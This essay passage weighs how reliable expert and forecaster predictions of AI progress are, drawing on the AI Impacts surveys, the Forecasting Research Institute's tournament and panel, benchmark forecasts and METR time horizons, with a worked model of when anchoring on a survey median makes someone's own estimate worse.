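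The problem matters for narrow tasks because charts often mix questions about tasks with questions about occupations. AI Impacts warns against comparing "math research", a task, with "AI researcher", an occupation. Math research has the earlier date on the 2017 chart, but this doesn't show that respondents thought AI research was harder. It is also unclear whether people forecast folding laundry or writing essays the way they forecast high-level machine intelligence, or more cautiously, as they forecast jobs.

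### Two disputes from other surveys

A far larger framing effect appeared in two surveys about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 risk of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop (Yarrow, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*).

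Expert dates for laundry may not be as fragile. The respondents were members of the public, and the institute had not tried the second format on the tournament's specialists or on its superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The examples changed along with the format, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from each. The format also has more room to change answers about tiny risks than answers about a task people consider about as likely as not. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% when asked for a percentage, and one in a million when asked for a ratio, because each looks small. For AI tasks, the largest gap between the wordings at ten years was about 50 percentage points.

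Yarrow mainly criticised a different survey run by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average prediction was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

Yarrow first complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Because there was no slower scenario to choose, the options might have led people to expect at least this much progress.

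An author of the panel's report, replying in a personal capacity, said that people who expected even less could still choose "slow" as the best match. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions covered a wider range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Yarrow answered, correctly, that nobody can measure the effect of a wording without testing another. The episode therefore shows only that the wording could have influenced the answers.

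The slow scenario now looks less ambitious, at least for intellectual work. In it, AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, but AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026. This doesn't improve the design of the question, because the panellists in 2025 couldn't have known that would happen.

The second complaint was that the institute first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress, when the panellists had predicted a share of votes. Yarrow compares this with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, since that is the most likely result, or 51%, which is the average over both possibilities. The panel's question didn't make clear which kind of answer to give. The report's author defended using predicted votes as a way to reward accuracy on a question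 with no objective answer. After further criticism, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

### The argument from instability

These cases invite a more radical objection to survey medians, which goes like this:

1. Changing the wording changes the answers, although it shouldn't.
2. People whose answers depend on the wording have no settled date in mind.
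3. If the respondents have no settled date in mind, the median of their answers measures nothing.

There is good evidence that a question's wording affects the forecasts, but the size of the effect varies by task. It is very large for Go and absent at ten years for five of the 32 tasks.

The claim about settled dates is also mostly right. Each person saw only one wording throughout the survey, so nobody gave both answers about the pop song, but because the wording was assigned at random, many people presumably would have contradicted themselves if they had seen both. But people can believe that a machine-made hit is likely in the next couple of decades and unlikely in the next two years without having an exact probability in mind for each year. "Ten years" and "about 30% within ten years" could both be honest attempts to put that belief into numbers.

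The answers depend on the task as well as the wording. The ten-year chances ran from 1% for writing a bestseller to 90% for Angry Birds, a much bigger difference than the wording made for any task. Medians can also be repeatable. The combined HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 one, with mostly different respondents. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers surveyed for the first time in 2019 also gave 2060.

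Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and they may repeat only because people share the same habits. The medians do roughly measure opinion, but they are too unstable to be precise. If a change of wording can turn 10 years into 20, it makes no sense to argue about whether the correct forecast is 10 years or 12.

The two wordings put the tasks in only partly the same order. Ranking the tasks by the years people named and by the ten-year chances gives a correlation of about 0.55, where 1 would be the same order. Much of that comes from four tasks that both groups thought were far off: proving publishable theorems, the Putnam competition, writing a bestseller and decoding a new language from one parallel text. Without them, the correlation is about 0.3. In 2016, the answers to both wordings showed that researchers expected AI to win at poker long before it proved publishable theorems, but they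 didn't support fine distinctions among the tasks in between. Agreement between the wordings didn't make the order right either, since AI has already managed two of the four tasks that both groups thought were far off.

Giving a range that covers both wordings is more honest than giving one date. For the pop song, the range would be 2026 to 2036, which looks sensible now that a song apparently made by AI has reached number 58. For the Putnam, it would be 2051 to 2066, but AI matched the best students in 2025. A range shows how much the wording changes the forecast, but it can't correct a mistake people make under both wordings.

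Changes over time are the most reliable results, as long as the wording stays the same. Between 2016 and 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 40 years away to 20 among people who named years. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years rose from 30% to 50%. Forecasts of FAOL also moved closer under both wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts for HLMI, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

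## How experts did on questions with exact answers

Much of the argument about the 2016 forecasts is over grading, such as whether ChatGPT's school essay was good enough. Since 2022, several groups have asked forecasters questions that leave less to dispute, such as what the best AI score on a given test will be by the end of a given year.

Researchers call such a test a benchmark. It has a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage solved. Other exact questions are about whether an event will happen by a given year, such as AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

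Making a question exact may mean that it no longer measures the ability people care about. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, points out that a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument, so a high score doesn't prove that the system could work everything out properly. Forecasters may also have to guess whether a company will publish a score, which has little to do with what its model can do.

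### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, which took far more effort than a 12-minute questionnaire. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

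By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results:

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
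| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. On the olympiad question, the squared error that went into the Brier score was 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. A 50% forecast would have given 0.25.

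The same kind of language model produced all four surprising results, as with the essay and question-answering tasks in the 2016 survey, so the evidence is closer to one large mistake than to four. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but the tournament's climate questions suggest that this may be because experts tend to expect faster progress, rather than because they know the field better. On two of the climate questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were further from the real figure. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the real cost was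 $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts 0.60 million, while the real figure was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. They may simply have been optimistic about new technology, which happened to be right for language models in 2022.

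### One year of benchmark scores

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected much faster progress. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to compare the forecasts with the results. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

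The 421 respondents were keen followers of AI, some with strong forecasting records, rather than a sample of AI researchers. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. While 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, only about 15% had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of this by 2047.

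| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real Python programs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

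On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the program supplied at the start, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Two benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, as the survey was starting.

For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was wrong by an average of 10 points. Assuming that scores would stay where they were after o3 would have given an average error of 30 points. The forecasters therefore had useful knowledge of how scores would change, at least over the next twelve months.

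The almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, however. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. These errors offset each other in the overall median, so a survey that closed a few weeks earlier would have looked much less accurate.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by seven points. They had sensible reasons to expect a higher score. For example, companies put effort into this benchmark, and scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI accepts these arguments and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%. It found that all the models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so there was still some room for a single model to score higher.

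The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrongly thought companies would hesitate to publish a high score because it would advertise their models' ability to attack computer systems. Their forecasts therefore depended as much on what companies would publish as on how good models would be at cybersecurity.

People could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the valid ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. That is very good calibration, but only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid range for each benchmark, and they may have been more careful forecasters than the rest.

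Even questions with exact answers were sometimes hard to settle. The organisers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded a final score of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. Another question, about whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could persuade people, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Still, these problems are small compared with the difficulty of deciding what counts as a good essay.

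### The panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to avoid several weaknesses of the older surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer new questions every month for at least three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

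Each question comes with background figures and a rule for settling it. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute also ties pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward people for giving their real opinion. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

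The experts still disagreed despite the extra care. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

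The institute does not seem to have published any accuracy scores for the panel, but this question can be scored because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 fits the description. The median forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The most optimistic quarter of the panel score below 0.04, and the most pessimistic quarter score above 0.49.

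These scores make the panel's sense of timing look better than it was, because an event would count the same whether it happened in 2026 or 2039. An expert who spread a 60% chance evenly over the years to 2040 would have put only about 5 percentage points before the end of November 2026.

A question from spring 2026 tests timing more directly. It uses a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task that the model can complete with a given reliability. Length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. For each model, METR fits a curve that can be written like this:

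p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter than h and often much shorter. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

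Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, 18 days later, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' median for the end of the year.

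The experts' forecast was reasonable. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. The recent trend was faster, and doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

May's figure appears to be the latest published measurement at 80% reliability, but models have improved since. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than the early Mythos Preview, and the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on its abilities. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

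That is presumably a 50% horizon, the figure METR usually emphasises. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, and for the best models in early 2026 the ratio was closer to eight. If either ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of between five and seven hours. With a few weeks of the year left, the panel's median of 3.4 hours is very probably too low.

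The difference between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means little, even though it could decide a bet. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So forecasters can usefully debate how fast the horizon is growing, but hardly its exact length.

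### Scores and real work

A model with a three-hour horizon can't be expected to do three hours of an employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually mark the results. The human times came from skilled contractors who were new to the project, more like new hires than experienced staff. In follow-up work, METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

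Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated METR's measurements to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He compared this with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and estimated from the ratios that the models' 80% horizon on the companies' real work was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

The 26.7 hours is a guess based on other benchmarks, so the size of the ratio is uncertain. But even the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured in May is about 15 times as long as 12 minutes. Part of the gap may exist because employees sometimes ask for things that are badly explained or impossible, while test designers try to remove such tasks.

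Other tests on real work had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real jobs from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

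None of this makes the panel's forecast wrong, because the panel was forecasting METR's number, but it does limit how the forecast can be used. A manager who wants to know when AI can take over an afternoon of a programmer's work would need to ask a different question, probably one that is harder to grade.

### Experts against other forecasters

Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to be statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

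The typical participant's forecasts were nevertheless less accurate than those made by assuming that nothing would change or by extending the current trend, neither of which takes expertise. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median was more accurate than assuming no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

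This result applies less well to AI. A no-change rule does badly when benchmark scores double in a year, as the AI 2025 figures show. Extending a trend is a better rule, but only if one picks the right trend. For METR's horizon, the usual formula is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then, and d is the number of months it takes to double. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) used this kind of reasoning in January 2026. The best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

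By March, METR had put the next version of Claude at around 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. She is an experienced forecaster who came third of the 421 people in the AI 2025 survey. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a time horizon of five hours. Doubling that every seven months gives 16 hours a year later, while doubling it every four months gives 40, about the working week that Faisal reported. Assuming the four-month rate would have beaten her forecast, but that meant trusting a couple of years of fast progress over the longer record.

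There is also reason to be cautious about the formula. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that the underlying progress was steady.

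On the panel, the public has been the most cautious group about most measures of progress. In 2025, the median member of the public expected the best FrontierMath score to be 50% in 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. The score was already 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the public's forecast implied a rise of less than ten points over the next five years. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, as they did about the 80% horizon, though they differed more on when that horizon would reach eight hours.

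Large open forecasting sites are another alternative to expert surveys. Metaculus forecasts about AI have beaten a simple rule, but by a smaller margin than the site's forecasts overall. The crowd may know less about AI than about other subjects, or the rule may work better on AI questions. Either way, a site's good record on elections or epidemics is not enough reason to trust its dates for AI.

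Accuracy over a year or two also does not identify the people to trust about the distant future. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. In the AI 2025 survey, those who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Murphy and colleagues hope to use short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts, but these early results are not encouraging.

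### Whether the errors run in one direction

Since 2022, forecasts of AI's performance in mathematics, language and code have mostly been too low. The forecasts were too low for all four AI results in the tournament, as were four of the five medians in the AI 2025 survey, though two of those four were very close. The AI 2025 respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone, but they also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

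Other forecasts predicted progress too early, especially those from people who expected an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. In the discussion that tdo started that month, a commenter pointed out that it was about 75%. Another noted that one of the scenario's curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the best measured horizon at that success rate was still only 1.5 hours.

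The forecasts may have been too low partly because of which questions people ask. A question with an exact answer needs a task that a computer or a clear rule can mark. As Newsroom America explains, companies can also use automatic marking to train models by trial and error, which has driven much of the progress in code and mathematics. Tasks that make forecasts easy to score are therefore also easier for AI to learn. We can't tell from benchmark results whether forecasts are also too low for work that nobody can mark automatically.

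Moving every date earlier is therefore a risky way to correct expert forecasts. Halving all the waiting times in the 2016 survey would have improved the forecast for publishable theorems but worsened the one for laundry.

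## Whether a flawed median helps or harms a debate

No simple rule can correct the survey medians, because some are decades too late and others too early. People debating AI have to use them as they are or do without them. Even wrong medians can help a debate, but they can also leave individuals with worse estimates than they started with.

### The case for a shared number

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues for published forecasts in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He is discussing catastrophes, but the argument applies equally to forecasts of AI tasks. He says people who debate policy already rely on forecasts but hardly ever state them. With a published figure, a speaker can say how far their own estimate is from it and what they think the forecasters missed. Karger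 says experts and superforecasters "might both be wrong", but even then everyone can see where the speaker started.

Suppose two people in 2016 were arguing about whether AI would soon prove new theorems, and they started from the survey's median forecast of 2066. One of them might have said that this was 30 years too late, because a computer can check proofs and so a machine can practise without a teacher. Although the forecast was badly wrong, disagreeing with it would have led that person to give a good reason for expecting an earlier date.

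Karger compares such forecasts with surveys of expected inflation. Economists have regularly forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for the Survey of Professional Forecasters since the 1960s. The comparison makes AI surveys look better than they are, because economists find out within a year or two how far off they were and have done so many times, whereas the 2016 task forecasts took ten years to produce one good set of results.

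The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is closer to the inflation model because it puts the same questions to the same people. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from nine months earlier of how much AI would change society by 2040, on a scale where 10 is as important as the rise of humans. The institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small increases reflect changed opinions rather than a change in who was asked.

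Stating numbers can also reveal what a disagreement is about. Karger describes a project with 22 people, in which a worried group put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by then. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore over timing, which would have been hard to discover if the groups had only called the risk "dangerous" or "overblown".

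However, the numbers didn't bring the two groups into agreement. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views. They also estimated how much their views would change if particular things happened by 2030. By those estimates, learning the answer to the most useful question would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

Disagreements about narrow tasks are easier to settle, since a robot that folds shirts as fast as a shop employee ends the argument about folding shirts. But people usually care about jobs or danger, and they can still disagree about those however many task forecasts are settled.

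### Anchors and borrowed authority

A number also influences the people who hear it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Although the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, the median estimate was 25% among people who had seen it stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

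Experts are susceptible too. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents different asking prices for the same house, then had them inspect and value it. The agents' valuations rose by about $41 for every extra $100 on the asking price, although few said it had influenced them.

A survey date, like an asking price but unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, contains some information, so people should usually move their estimates a little towards it. But they may move too far without noticing. Neither experiment was about AI, and the pull of a survey date could be weaker or stronger than in those experiments.

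An exact year also looks more certain than it is. Adamczewski gives an 80% chance that machines will be able to take over all tasks or occupations by 2103. But about a quarter of the experts put the chance at 25% or less, and about another quarter put it at or near 100%.

The word "experts" adds to the effect, even though AI Impacts assigned tasks to respondents at random, not by expertise. Karger concedes that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and will find it easier to trust an analyst who explains the mechanisms behind a forecast. He contrasts such numbers with a retail sales index he helps produce, whose makers can state exactly how they calculate it. Survey respondents may have had quite different reasons for their dates, so a critic has no single argument behind the median to examine.

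Definitions also get lost as people repeat a forecast. Sarma and colleagues are more careful with the surveys than most and quote the dates for both HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every occupation). But they write that FAOL requires "economic deployment" as well as capability. AI Impacts had told respondents the opposite: "Think feasibility, not adoption". The 69 years between the two dates are a sign that the answers are inconsistent, but this mistake makes the gap look like a sensible delay between inventing a machine and using it.

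### Which dates people quote

Anyone who wants an early or a late date can usually find one in the surveys. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

Seven articles is a small sample, and the choice may not have been dishonest, since "every task" is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. But readers of those six articles saw the 2047 date and not the 2116 one. Only one of the 20 articles quoted dates for narrow tasks, and it covered just two of the 39, building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model. Both had dates of 2028 or earlier.

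Adamczewski pools the two questions because he thinks readers will remember only one headline date whatever the researchers do. Pooling prevents people from choosing the date they like, but it also hides the contradiction between the answers to the two questions, which is one of the most useful things the survey found. A debate can consider both dates, even if a newspaper headline may have room for only one.

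A similar dispute concerned the abstract of the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. The abstract gives dates for several tasks, then reports that researchers saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks in 45 years and of automating all jobs in 120 years. A critic objected in an online discussion that a hurried reader would take this for a list of credible expert opinions. The critic considered the last two figures the paper's most damaging result because they contradict each other, which suggests that researchers' forecasts are a poor guide. The critic added that the paper's discussion mostly gives reasons to trust experts, whereas Katja Grace, who led the survey, had concluded that their opinions deserved much less weight.

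The abstract gives both figures in the same sentence, so nobody who quoted only the first can blame the researchers for hiding the second. Grace and colleagues were much more direct in their later paper, where they discuss the gap and warn that expert predictions are not a reliable guide. But the critic was right about the abstract, because most people read no further and nothing in it tells them that the two figures are hard to reconcile.

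### When a forecast is worse than no forecast

Whether a published date improves someone's own estimate depends on how wrong the date is and how far the person moves towards it. Suppose a person gives the median a weight of w and their own estimate the rest:

new estimate = w × median + (1 − w) × own estimate

P is the mean squared error of the person's own estimate, and F is that of the median, including any consistent tendency to be early or late. If the person's own estimates are right on average, and their errors are unrelated to the median's, then:

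mean squared error of the new estimate = w²F + (1 − w)²P

The median does harm when this is larger than P. Multiplying out the brackets, subtracting P from both sides and dividing by w gives w(P + F) > 2P, or:

w > 2P / (P + F)

The best weight is half of this limit, P / (P + F).

Greta, for example, is typically wrong by 4 years about when AI will manage a task, and the survey median by 8. Squaring these errors gives P = 16 and F = 64. The limit is 32/80 = 0.4, and the best weight is 0.2.

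| Weight Greta gives the median | Her typical error in years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 8.0 |

Even if Greta gives the median the best possible weight, her estimate becomes only about five months more accurate. If she averages the median equally with her own estimate, she ends up about six months less accurate, and if she adopts the median, she ends up four years less accurate.

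The median can mislead a specialist, but it can help Hugo, who knows little about AI and is typically wrong by 12 years. His limit is about 1.4, and since no weight can be more than 1, the median can't make his estimates worse on average. Adopting it outright would cut his typical error from 12 years to 8.

The anchoring experiments measured something close to w. The estate agents' estimates moved $41 for every $100 difference in the asking price, a weight of 0.41. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, a difference of 55 on the wheel moved estimates by 20 points, a weight of about 0.36. If a survey date influenced Greta as strongly as the asking price influenced the agents, that influence would cancel all the benefit she could get from the date.

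She also can't know F in advance. AI has since done 15 of the tasks in the 2016 survey, and for 13 of them the median dates had a typical error of about 3 years. Including the other two, both in mathematics, raises it to nearly 13 years, and nobody knew in 2016 which tasks would have the large errors. Both figures leave out overdue tasks, such as laundry. The median could not have harmed Greta at any weight if its typical error were 3 years, but at 13 years it would have harmed her at any weight above about 0.2.

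The formula is also too kind to the median if both estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let C be the average of Greta's error multiplied by the median's error. The limit then becomes:

w > 2(P − C) / (P + F − 2C)

In Greta's case, C can be at most 4 × 8 = 32. If C is 8, the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If C is 16, the limit is zero, and giving the median any weight makes her less accurate. When C is negative, because one estimate tends to be early where the other is late, she can safely give the median more weight.

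Shared errors are likely in practice. Greta reads much the same news as the researchers, and language models surprised nearly everyone. If her estimates and the median are both consistently too late, C rises as well.

The median may also have already influenced Greta's own estimate. Suppose she reads about the median date in three articles and moves a fifth of the way towards it each time. The median's weight in her estimate is 0.2 after the first article, 0.36 after the second and 0.49 after the third, which is over the limit. An easy precaution is for her to write down an estimate before looking at the survey. She can then state her distance from the median, which is all that Karger's argument requires, without moving towards it.

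### Conditions for quoting a median

The harm comes mostly from medians that are less accurate than they look and from people who give them too much weight. Five habits help with one or both:

- Give the date when people answered, not the date of publication, which for the 2023 survey was two years later.
- Check whether AI has already done the task. In 2022, a quick search would have shown that the forecast for poker was useless.
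- Quote the dates from both wordings, and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
- Say what would count as success, who would judge it and, for a benchmark, which version of the test.
- Put a trend line next to the median if there is one, and say which years it is based on.

As a further safeguard, Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on what would make people reconsider. In their example, planners who assume that general human-level AI is far away should revise that assumption once AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks. People who use a task median could likewise agree on a measurement that would make them drop it.

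Few medians pass every test. There is no standard trend line for laundry, for example, and the charts in the survey papers don't show the middle half of the answers. Someone can still quote a median that fails a test if they mention what is missing, but it deserves less weight.

### Eight-hour software tasks

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists forecast when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

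When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon on METR's measure was 1.5 hours. The figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview came out three days before the survey closed, so most panellists probably hadn't seen it.

AI had not yet managed eight-hour tasks at 80% success, but it may well have done so at 50%. The 50% horizon of about 12 hours that Cotra cited in March had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In April, a newspaper could therefore have defensibly reported either that AI could already do eight-hour tasks or that experts didn't expect this until 2030. Anyone quoting the forecast has to include the success rate.

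The institute's announcement gives one median per group, for a single wording of the question, but the panellists' forecasts for the end of 2026 make it possible to check whether their answers are consistent. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implied that the horizon would double about every seven months for the rest of that year. It would then need to double only about every 34 months to reach eight hours by the middle of 2030. The superforecasters' answers imply that the doubling time lengthens to about 15 months, and the public's imply more than seven years.

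Some panellists may have expected investment to dry up, and the two medians may come from different people. But such a large, sudden slowdown would have been very unlike the trend METR had recorded until then. It seems more likely that panellists based their forecasts for the end of 2026 on the current score, and their forecasts for eight hours on a year that felt suitably far away.

The "80% success" criterion is also less solid than it sounds, because it is an average across tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours may complete some eight-hour tasks every time and fail others every time. In METR's example for a 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

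The test also had few long tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) noted that it contained only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the tasks took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

A model's score also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR introduced this version of the test in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model hadn't changed. A forecast about an eight-hour horizon on METR's measure therefore needs to specify the test version.

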